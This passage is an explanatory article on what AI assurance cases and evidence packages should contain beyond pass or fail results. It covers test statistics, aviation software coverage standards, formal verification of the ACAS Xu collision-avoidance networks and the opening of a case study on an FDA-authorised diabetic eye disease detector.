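# Evidence packages in AI testing: what an assurance case should contain beyond pass or fail results

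## What an evidence package is and why a pass is not enough

In AI testing, an evidence package is the set of results, records, limitations and analyses that testers give to whoever decides whether to deploy a system. An assurance case is a structured argument, based on this package, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Regulators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military equipment asked for safety cases long before anyone applied them to machine learning. AI developers and governments have begun to adopt the method, partly because a pass or fail result alone gives decision-makers so little information.

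Suppose a health service plans to put a chatbot on its website to answer adults' questions about over-the-counter painkillers. It expects a million questions a day. It fears that an answer will recommend more than the maximum safe dose. Its testers ask the chatbot 10,000 questions, find no such answer and record a pass.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Let p be the chance that any one answer is dangerous. If the test questions are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the largest remaining p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that zero failures in n independent, representative trials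 put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

For the chatbot, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 dangerous answers a day at a million questions a day. The true number may well be zero, but the clean test result is consistent with any number up to 300.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did the same arithmetic in reverse, starting from the true failure rate. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 90.5%. For the chatbot, those rates would mean 100 and 10 dangerous answers a day. More tests help, but lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 29 clean trials for a bound of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. To bring the chatbot's bound down to one dangerous answer a day, the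 testers would need about three million clean trials.

Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for people who pool drug studies, gives the rule of three and warns that zero recorded events do not show a treatment is harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly a trial monitored for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Likewise, if the people grading the chatbot's answers overlook half of the dangerous ones, the bound of 300 a day covers only those they would notice, and the bound on all dangerous answers is 600 a day.

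The rule also depends on its two conditions, and AI tests often break both. Test writers tend to produce questions in families by rewording a template, and a system that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. In Kaur's example, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. With that divisor, the chatbot's 10,000 tests carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Kaur calls the correction a first approximation, but the more exact methods also raise the bound.

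Unrepresentative tests do more damage, because no formula can correct for them. If nobody in the test misspelled a drug's name, a clean result puts no limit on how often the system could fail for people who do. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so how well the test prompts represent them is still unknown.

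Clean results are still useful evidence about common failures. If a failure would occur once in a hundred uses, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%, and seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined are larger than that. The same clean result becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence against a failure a thousand times rarer.

### What the pass leaves out

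Even a large and representative test, whatever its sample size, can't establish that the system in use is still the one that was tested. Srivastava calls what is tested the configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. If any of these changes, an old result may no longer apply. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence research laboratory, advises developers to retest whenever they change data, algorithm or hardware, but they can do this only if they know that something has changed. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort questions put to British prime ministers by topic, once in April 2026 and again in September. Yorke called the model by its general name instead of specifying a dated snapshot, and so could not separate the effect of different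 settings from any change in the model over those five months.

The test conditions matter as much as the version tested. Dstl distinguishes the inputs an algorithm can accept from the smaller set expected in operation. Within that smaller set, it picks out inputs that arrive when another component has failed, such as pictures from a faulty camera, and inputs that an attacker has crafted. A test of ten thousand polite, well-spelled questions could include neither of these harder kinds of input.

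A count of failures also gives every failure the same weight. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for specifying what an AI agent must do before deployment, warns that an aggregate accuracy score can hide a small set of unacceptable errors. Testers can also count only the failures that somebody has defined. The health service defined a dangerous answer as one that gives a dose above the adult maximum. If a mother asked about her four-year-old and received the correct adult dose, the answer would count as a pass.

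In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on decades of work on safety-critical software. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, which had missed or underrated a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, an industry can become very good at passing tests and still have accidents, all of them from hazards the tests didn't adequately cover.

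Results also vary between runs and between setups. Yorke ran one unchanged setup five times over 1,200 questions, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. Eight reasonable setups of the same model had similar scores against human coders, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label but the human coders had chosen another, so agreement between setups did not guarantee correctness.

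In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored this kind of variation in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They ran each task several times, computed (2p̂ − 1)² from its success rate p̂, and averaged the results over tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of its tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36. Both have a success rate of 80%, but a user can plan around only the first agent's failures, because they always fall on the same tasks. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that 24 months of releases had brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability.

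Finally, testers can't learn from a clean run what happens after a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a critical system as moving between four states: normal working, internal error, a safe stop with little loss, and failure with harm. Much of such a system's safety comes from how it recovers from the error state. Testers learn about this only through recovery tests, in which they cause faults on purpose. For the chatbot, nobody yet knows whether staff would notice a dangerous answer, or how fast they could reach the person who received it.

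### Why AI widens the gaps

Engineers can't test ordinary software on every input either, but they have a specification and code they can read. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that aircraft makers verify software with quite elementary methods, chiefly code review, static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it) and testing. These methods work because engineers understand how the program behaves in each circumstance. When two inputs take the same path through the code, a test of one is good evidence about the other.

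Machine learning weakens the inference from tested inputs to untested ones. Dstl describes how, in a traditional system, each broad requirement breaks down into smaller, precise ones, each with its own test. In a learned system, a large part of the requirements exists only as examples in the training data, such as pictures labelled as cats, so a reviewer has no written rule to check. There is also usually no simple description of the right output from which to generate tests automatically, and when a test fails, it can be hard to know what to change.

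*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training it, so the list of hazards is never quite complete. Evaluators often lack a fixed standard of correctness and instead compare the system with a human or an older system that nobody certified. The company that deploys an application may also depend on a model that another company updates without notice.

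Agents' sensitivity to small changes in input makes these problems worse. Rabanser and colleagues reword instructions, so that "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan", and reorder the fields in the data an agent reads. A person would hardly notice these changes, but an agent's success rate can fall, so a pass on one wording is weaker evidence about another than a programmer would expect.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and robustness checks deliver "very low confidence" in learned components. Kaur gives such tests more credit. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the standards differ. A few hundred tests without a failure are good evidence about failures at a rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence about the limit of one failure in a billion hours that applies to aviation's most critical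 functions. Where the stricter standard applies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simple and well-understood component that checks the learned one's output. A guard helps only if someone can show that it works, which takes an argument as well as tests.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case has three basic parts. A claim is a statement about the system that the case is meant to support, and it must be definite enough to be true or false. Evidence consists of the facts that testers and others have established, such as test counts, field records or expert reviews. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby add the defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument might be wrong.

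The health service could add a dose filter to the chatbot, an ordinary program that reads each answer, looks up the drug and blocks any dose above the maximum. The top claim might then be that version 4 of the chatbot, with the filter on, will give adults who ask in English about their own use of painkillers fewer than one dangerous answer a day, at a million questions a day. Three smaller claims support this one.

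| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a dangerous answer at most 3 times in 10,000 | 10,000 test questions with the filter off, no dangerous answer | Rule of three | Staff wrote the questions, and the public may ask differently |
| The filter misses at most 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 | The filter blocked all 3,000 dangerous answers that testers planted | Rule of three | The planted answers gave doses in figures, and the model may write "a couple more" |
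| The chatbot answers only the questions that the case covers | 3,000 questions about children, all of which the chatbot passed to a nurse | Rule of three | Some parents will not mention that the patient is a child |

The argument for the top claim multiplies the first two bounds. Three in 10,000 times 1 in 1,000 comes to 3 in 10 million, or 0.3 dangerous answers a day, comfortably below one. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two hold together with at least 90%.)

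That multiplication is the weakest step in the case. Srivastava writes the chance of harm as the chance of a failure times the chance that the failure then gets past the controls. The second factor has to describe the errors the model really makes, but the testers measured it on errors they made up. If the model's own errors are phrased in a way the filter cannot read, the filter removes nothing and the bound goes back to 300 a day. The evidence would be the same whether or not this happens, so a factor of a thousand depends on one unexamined step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them give the appearance of assurance and leave the inference untested.

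Once the doubt is written down as a defeater, testers can act on it. They could provoke the model into real dangerous answers, by pressing it with hostile questions or by using an earlier and worse version, and run the filter on those. If the filter blocks them, the defeater is much weaker. If it does not, the designers have found a fault before the public did. Bloomfield and Rushby require that each defeater in a finished case be either refuted or openly accepted as residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of the process. Dstl similarly advises testers to try to make the system misbehave, and warns that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably did not look hard enough.

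Researchers disagree about how strict the argument must be. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together entail the larger one, and they want a conclusion that no conceivable new information would overturn. Lee and colleagues think that AI pushes assurance towards statistical inference and comparison, where that kind of certainty cannot be achieved. The chatbot case suggests that the strict standard can still be useful. Its top argument becomes deductive when the missing premise is added, that the planted errors resemble the real ones. The premise remains uncertain, but reviewers can now see it and know to focus on it.

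### Notations, a standard and a short history

Engineers usually draw larger cases as diagrams, in one of two common notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the three parts above as its boxes. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls the claims goals and breaks them into smaller goals until each one rests on evidence, with further boxes for context and justification. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance on explaining AI decisions from the British data protection regulator, gives a small example. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that its developers trained it on deliberately difficult inputs, and the evidence is records showing that they did. Training on difficult inputs is a reason to expect robustness but doesn't establish it, so a careful reader would still ask someone to measure it.

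ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), specifies the structure and vocabulary of assurance cases. It defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context. It does not require a particular notation or set requirements for the quality of the contents. A case can therefore conform to the standard and still be bad, so the reader has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

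*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. This was part of a move away from rules that told operators what to build. Regulators instead set goals, and operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met them. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The British defence standard 00-56 defined a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment, and engineers still cite that definition. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted the method because it seemed sensible, without conclusive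 evidence that it works.

### The decision and the report that informs it

A decision to deploy is binary, since a chatbot is either on the website or not. Srivastava lists five possible outcomes (deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop), but each is still a yes or no to running a particular system within a particular scope, and "restrict" is a yes for a smaller scope. The report behind the decision doesn't have to be binary, and it loses information when testers make it so.

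Srivastava proposes a framework, not yet validated in use, that keeps three separate records. The test result holds counts and intervals. The evidence assessment gives each claim a status: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The deployment decision records who authorised what, and until when. A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper bound is at or below a threshold fixed before the test. Before the chatbot had a filter, it passed every test, but the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers was 3 in 10,000. With a threshold of one in a million, the right status for the claim was "unresolved", which a report that said only "pass" would not have shown.

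Another reason to keep the two apart is that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and testers have no special authority to judge that. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. This regulator should require enough clean tests to shift the odds a hundredfold. That takes 9,204 clean tests to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, and 92,097 to do the same for 1 in 10,000. The chatbot's 10,000 tests would satisfy this regulator about the first rate but not the second. A regulator who weighed the mistakes differently would apply a different threshold to the same report. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* notes that in military testing, the authority that decides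 how much evidence is enough typically sits outside the test organisation.

Recent proposals largely agree on what the person deciding should receive. *AI-GRACE* asks for the claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other AI systems with bodies, adds the changes or observations that should trigger a restriction or a new round of validation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, asks authors to name the decision at stake, the results that would lead to each action, and the uses that readers should avoid. The depth should vary with the stakes. Dstl expects far more for a system that runs in thousands of copies for years than for a handful in brief use. With those differences of scale, a package usually contains:

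- the decision that it serves, and who will take that decision
- the exact version of the system, with its prompts, tools, data and safeguards
- the intended use and the operating domain, meaning the conditions for which the claims hold
- the hazards, each with its severity and a recorded link to its requirement and tests (traceability)
- the acceptance criteria, and proof that someone fixed them before testing
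- the test methods, and the coverage they reached
- the results, as counts with denominators, uncertainty and the spread between repeated runs
- the known limitations, including the failures that testers found and the conditions they did not try
- the recovery behaviour after faults, errors and departures from the operating domain
- the argument from evidence to claims, with its defeaters and the answers to them
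- the residual risk, as an upper bound or as a plain admission that nobody can estimate it
- the people who produced and reviewed the evidence, and their ties to the developer
- the date on which the evidence expires, and the changes that would void it sooner

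## Aircraft collision avoidance: traceability and coverage

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original version looks up the advisory in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes this table as a grid of 120 million situations, with a score for each advisory in each one. The table fills more than 2 gigabytes, but the older computers on certified aircraft would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes.

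Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A single network took up only 2.4 megabytes but needed 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks allowed 1,451 near mid-air collisions and the table allowed 1,472, so by this measure the two were about equally safe.

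Certification requires more than a good test result. Developers of aviation software must also link each requirement to its tests and measure how much the tests cover. The established methods for doing this assume that a programmer wrote the software.

### How aviation assures ordinary software

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. The standard grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. It requires more evidence for software whose failure would be more severe.

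Developers must record links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links forward to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and back from the code to find any that serves no requirement and might behave in unintended ways in flight.

Structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests exercised. Developers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that no test reached. Such code suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

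Suppose a program should alert if an intruder is near and closing. The table compares the correct code with a version in which the programmer typed OR instead of AND.

| Intruder near | Intruder closing | Correct code (AND) | Faulty code (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| No | No | No alert | No alert |
| Yes | No | No alert | Alert |
| No | Yes | No alert | Alert |

A tester who tries only "near and closing" and "neither" sees both outcomes of the decision, but the faulty code still passes. MC/DC requires the tester to show that each condition matters by changing it alone. For "closing", the tester keeps the intruder near and tries it closing and not closing. For "near", the tester keeps it closing and tries it near and far. The two pairs share a test, so there are three tests in all, and the faulty code fails two of them. For n conditions, MC/DC needs at least n +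 1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ. With eight conditions, that is at least 9 tests instead of 256.

### Why code coverage fails for a neural network

The code of a neural network is short and repetitive. For each layer, the program multiplies the inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. In the ACAS Xu networks, this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. According to an account of *DeepXplore* (2017), one input or a handful can execute all of this code. MC/DC adds almost nothing, because a ReLU has only one condition.

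Each network has about 300 ReLUs and computes a different linear function for each pattern of ReLUs that are on and off. There could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ patterns. A few tests could switch every ReLU on and off at least once and still miss nearly all of the patterns.

Traceability also fails, because none of the roughly 11,000 weights in each small network corresponds to a requirement such as "warn when an intruder is close". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), like Dstl, warns that written requirements may not fully describe what a learned system does.

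Julian and colleagues found a fault that code coverage could not have revealed. The working system adjusts the table's scores before using them. For example, it lowers the score for "clear of conflict" just after a strong turn, so that an alert does not end too early. They had trained the networks without these adjustments, and the networks reversed the direction of a turn more often than expected, at a rate of 4.35% against 2.70% for the table. When they retrained the networks to match the adjusted advisories, the rate fell to 3.14%, still higher than the table's. For a learned system, the trace therefore has to run from the requirement to the training data and the training method, because a fault like this one comes from the training and not from a faulty line of code.

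### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. They searched for inputs that both raised this share and made several similar networks disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the correct answer in advance. On average, their inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs.

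In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether higher coverage makes tests better. Using a method designed to raise coverage, they generated 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks that classified pictures or predicted steering angles. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and fault detection, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images look less natural. The measure was sensitive to its threshold. In their example of a six-neuron network, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

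These experiments counted a fault when a small, deliberate change to an image fooled the network, so they provide weaker evidence about faults that arise in ordinary use. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that earlier studies looked more promising because they searched for inputs that fool networks. The faults they found probably resulted more from that search than from high coverage.

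Researchers have since tried more elaborate measures. One of the best known, neural coverage or NLC (2023), measures how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that it lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce the score. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured drops of up to 10.42% from reordering alone. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to judge what share of the work is done.

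The evidence for language models is no better. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested older and newer coverage measures on models of several designs. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures respond to novelty and hardly at all to error. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. A developer could therefore reasonably report neuron coverage as a rough check on test variety, but it can't fill the role MC/DC has in ordinary software.

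### Covering requirements, conditions and combinations

Testers can also measure coverage without looking at the neurons. Requirement coverage is the share of requirements that have at least one test with a recorded result. It works for any kind of system, but it doesn't show whether any requirements are missing, and it counts a requirement with one weak test the same as one with a thousand good tests.

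Coverage of the operating domain is the share of the intended conditions of use that the tests include. ACAS Xu can be checked over much more of its domain than most AI systems, because the table provides a reference answer at each of its 120 million grid points. Julian and colleagues compared their single large network with the table at every point, and the preferred advisory differed at 2.02% of them, or about 2.4 million.

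This comparison leaves out situations between the grid points, where the network also gives advisories. It also covers only one intruder at a time, although the system must be able to handle up to 30. For encounters with many aircraft, Julian and colleagues describe one simulation, in which ten aircraft stayed at least 5,564 feet apart for 80 seconds. A coverage report for the whole domain should therefore present single-intruder and multi-aircraft encounters separately, because the evidence for one intruder is much stronger.

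Most systems have no such table, so their testers must choose which combinations of conditions to try. Suppose they describe an encounter by five conditions: the intruder's distance, direction and speed, the time until loss of vertical separation, and the level of sensor noise. If each condition has four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. Many faults require particular values of only two conditions, so testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition. Five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160 value pairs.

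Each test sets all five conditions and so covers 10 value pairs. Sixteen carefully chosen tests cover each of the 160 pairs exactly once. No smaller set could cover them all, because distance and direction alone have 16 value pairs and a test can contain only one of them.

| What the testers want to cover | Total | Covered by the 16 tests | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of two conditions together | 160 | 160 | 0 |
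| Values of three conditions together | 640 | 160 | 480 |
| Values of all five conditions together | 1,024 | 16 | 1,008 |

Suppose the system fails only when the intruder is near, it approaches from the left, and sensor noise is high. The 16 tests include each pair of these conditions but may not include all three together. The set covers only a quarter of the 640 triples, so unless the testers chose this triple on purpose, they have a three in four chance of missing the fault. A set of 64 tests, four times as many, can cover every triple.

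A report of "100% pairwise coverage" can therefore be true even when the test set skips 98% of the full combinations. To interpret the figure, a reader also needs the list of conditions and the boundaries of their values. If "near" means anything under 2,000 feet, one test at 1,900 feet counts for the whole range. If the list omits the number of intruder aircraft, every test could involve just one and coverage would still be 100%. Testers also choose these cases for variety, not to match real traffic, so a reader can't use the rule of three to derive a failure rate from a clean result. Regulators of automated cars have to choose conditions and boundaries too when they ask which traffic scenarios a manufacturer has covered.

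### Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification can cover inputs that tests miss, because it proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks by searching for counterexamples. The program writes the network's weighted sums as linear equations, and each ReLU as a rule that links its input b to its output f = max(0, b). It then adds the opposite of the property, for instance that an intruder is straight ahead and the network still selects the advisory "clear of conflict". Any solution that satisfies all of these conditions includes an input that violates the property. If there is no solution, the property is proved.

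The ReLUs make the search hard because treating each of the 300 as two cases, on and off, could produce 2³⁰⁰ separate problems. Reluplex instead starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. In practice, it could leave many of the ReLUs unsplit.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Some apply to most of the networks and others to only one, which gives 171 checks in total.

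| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for clear of conflict stays on the good side of a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the networks never advise clear of conflict (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
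| Six properties of single networks, such as a strong right turn for a near intruder from the left | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

A count of 130 successes alone would omit most of what a decision-maker needs. In 35 of the 36 violations, the networks gave "clear of conflict" the worst rating although the intruder was far away. The researchers traced this to a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory, and the behaviour was later judged acceptable. That judgement may well be right, but the requirement was relaxed after the networks had failed to meet it, so an evidence package should record who relaxed it and why.

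The remaining violation was a real fault in which one network deviated from the table when it should have advised either "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn. Simulations had already exposed the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about that network would have to be repeated.

The five time-outs are neither passes nor failures. All ten properties had a test, so requirement coverage was 100%, but the property that a certain network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large was neither proved nor disproved. Proofs can also be slow. The 41 successful proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total, and one proof about a single network took 50 hours.

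The method is also difficult to scale. *MUC-G4* (2025) still used the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark, eight years after Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But two of the image classifiers that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested have more than 500,000 neurons each, and large language models are far bigger.

### One complete trace row

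Reluplex directly links a written requirement for ACAS Xu to a result, which the system's weights alone could not do. One of Katz and colleagues' properties, for an intruder directly ahead, supplies most of a row in a trace table, although they did not present their work in that form.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Result | Open gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft hits an oncoming intruder because the system advised clear of conflict | With a fast oncoming intruder directly ahead, at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the networks never advise clear of conflict | Reluplex search for a violating input in 42 of the 45 networks | No violating input in any of the 42 | The range stops at 1,500 feet. Rounding errors could matter. Nobody has proved that the advised turn avoids the collision |

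The last column is the most useful for the person who decides on deployment. The result is 42 out of 42, but the hazard includes intruders at 1,000 feet and the requirement does not. A reviewer can see this gap by comparing the first two columns, without understanding the mathematics. If an engineer retrains one of the 42 networks, the links also lead back to the requirement that needs a new proof and the hazard that lacks evidence until then.

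Reluplex establishes which advisory a network gives, but a separate analysis would have to show that an aircraft following the advisory stays clear of the intruder. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that identified safe regions for a table-based version of the system.

### Rounding errors and a fallback to the table

A proof about a network usually treats its numbers as exact, but computers round them at every step, both when running the network on the aircraft and when searching for a proof. Suppose a strong left turn scores better than clear of conflict by one part in a billion. The proof holds for exact numbers, but a rounding error slightly larger than that margin could reverse the order on the aircraft and produce the forbidden advisory. Katz and colleagues tried to limit rounding error in their own program, which checked its accumulated error after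 every 5,000 of its main calculation steps and restored its figures if the error exceeded one millionth. They left exact replay of the results and independently checkable proofs to future work.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to defeat image classifiers that a verification program had declared robust within a certain range. They constructed images inside that range that the classifiers got wrong. Their experiments did not involve ACAS Xu, but rounding error is not specific to image classifiers. One remedy is to require a safety margin in the proof that is larger than any rounding error the computer could make. The package should then state the network version, arithmetic and hardware for which the proof holds.

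In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed a different remedy for unproved properties, a hybrid system that keeps part of the original table. They divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove, for each region, that the network's advisory agrees with what the table allows. The aircraft uses the network where the proof succeeds and the table everywhere else.

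In this design, where a proof times out and leaves a gap in the trace, the aircraft uses the table for that region instead of relying on an unproved network. Carrying that part of the table takes some memory, so the saving depends on how many regions the developers can prove. Developers can use this approach only if they have a trusted older system to fall back on, and they still have to test the switch to it as recovery behaviour.

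### Aviation rules for machine learning in 2026

EASA's AI rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

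An unmanned aircraft that followed ACAS Xu's advisories without human supervision would probably fall outside the first proposal. EASA classes this kind of operation as level 3, advanced automation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released the first draft of its guidance to cover level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

EASA already advises other authorities to ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it links to the safety assessment. It gives developers less help producing those links. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on how to carry assumptions about the operating domain down to the AI component and then to its neural networks. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty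 about how to certify machine learning for uses such as collision avoidance.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee writing it was formed in 2019 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, and EUROCAE opened the draft for public comment that same month. The standard missed the June 2026 date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. In June 2027, the group plans to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

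## A detector of diabetic eye disease: fixed thresholds and stated limitations

Medical regulators accepted a machine-learning system years before aviation had a standard for one. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor also reading the image. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, the name used in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

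In a primary care clinic, a staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The program checks the quality of the photographs and gives no result if they are too poor. Otherwise, it reports whether it has detected "more than mild" disease, which includes diabetic swelling near the centre of the retina. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others come back for another test, normally after 12 months.

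### The 2017 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. At a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, three experts graded the photographs without seeing the program's output, and their majority vote was the reference standard, the answer treated as correct.

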